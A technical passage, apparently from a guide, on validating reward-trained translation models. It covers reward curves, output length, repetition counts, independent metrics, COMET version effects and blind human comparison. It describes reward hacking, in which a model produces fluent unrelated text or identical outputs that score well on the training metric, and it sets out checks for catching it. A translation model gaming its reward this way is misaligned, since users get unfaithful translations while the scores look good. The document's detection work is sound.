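If the best-response reward falls while the mean holds steady, the loss or the choice of pairs is the likely cause. If both rise, only the remaining signals can show whether the translations have improved.

**Length and language.** The average length can look normal while some translations double in length and others lose half their content, so it helps to check the extremes too. It also helps to track how strongly output length depends on source length, because a model that writes the same review for every sentence may have an ordinary average length but will show no such dependence. Zouhar and colleagues recommend setting the COMET score to zero for translations that are empty or that a language-identification program places in the wrong language. Neither check catches fluent text in the right language that is unrelated to the source. German sentences of this kind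 had an average COMET score of 0.373.

**Repetition.** Entropy can reveal a collapse, but it barely changes when one begins. If 30 of 3,003 translations were identical and the rest all different, the entropy would fall only from 11.55 to 11.50 bits. Counting how often the most frequent output occurs would show the 30 copies. If the count ignores capitals and punctuation, it also includes copies that differ only in those, such as the two versions of the hotel review. Some repetition is legitimate in short sentences, so the right comparison is the same count for the references.

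The unrelated metric should differ from the training metric in both its underlying network and its training data. BLEURT and BERTScore both build on BERT-type networks, and in Yan and colleagues' runs they had a correlation of 0.82 even for translation out of English, where BLEURT training did the most damage. A string-based metric such as chrF is more independent, but it also falls when a model finds good new wording. A fall in chrF is therefore a reason to read the sentences where it disagrees most with the training metric, but it doesn't prove that quality has dropped. If the team uses the unrelated metric to choose the checkpoint, that metric is no longer independent, and the final evaluation needs a different one.

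The software version and numerical precision have to stay the same too. Zouhar and colleagues scored the same English–Chinese translations with the same COMET model and got 0.911 with an old version of the software and 0.862 with a newer one. That difference is about four times the gain that Pombal and colleagues got by selecting with COMET. Running COMET at 8-bit precision raised its English–German score from 0.822 to 0.852 but lowered its accuracy in ranking systems from 0.885 to 0.385.

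In a blind comparison, human judges see translations from the original model and the trained model in random order, without being told which is which. They should also see the source sentence, not only the reference. If they compare translations of 100 randomly chosen sentences and half are ties, a 33 to 17 split among the rest would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If the trained model loses 80 per cent of decisive comparisons, this test would detect it about 99 per cent of the time. Detecting a small gain like the one Shu and colleagues reported would require hundreds more sentences.

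A random sample of 100 translations has a 37 per cent chance of missing a fault that affects 1 per cent of translations, so the judges can also read a second batch chosen to find rare errors. This batch contains sentences with the largest reward gains, sentences on which the metrics disagree most, and sentences with names or numbers. Faults are most likely in these sentences, but they are not typical, so only the random batch can show whether the model has improved on average.
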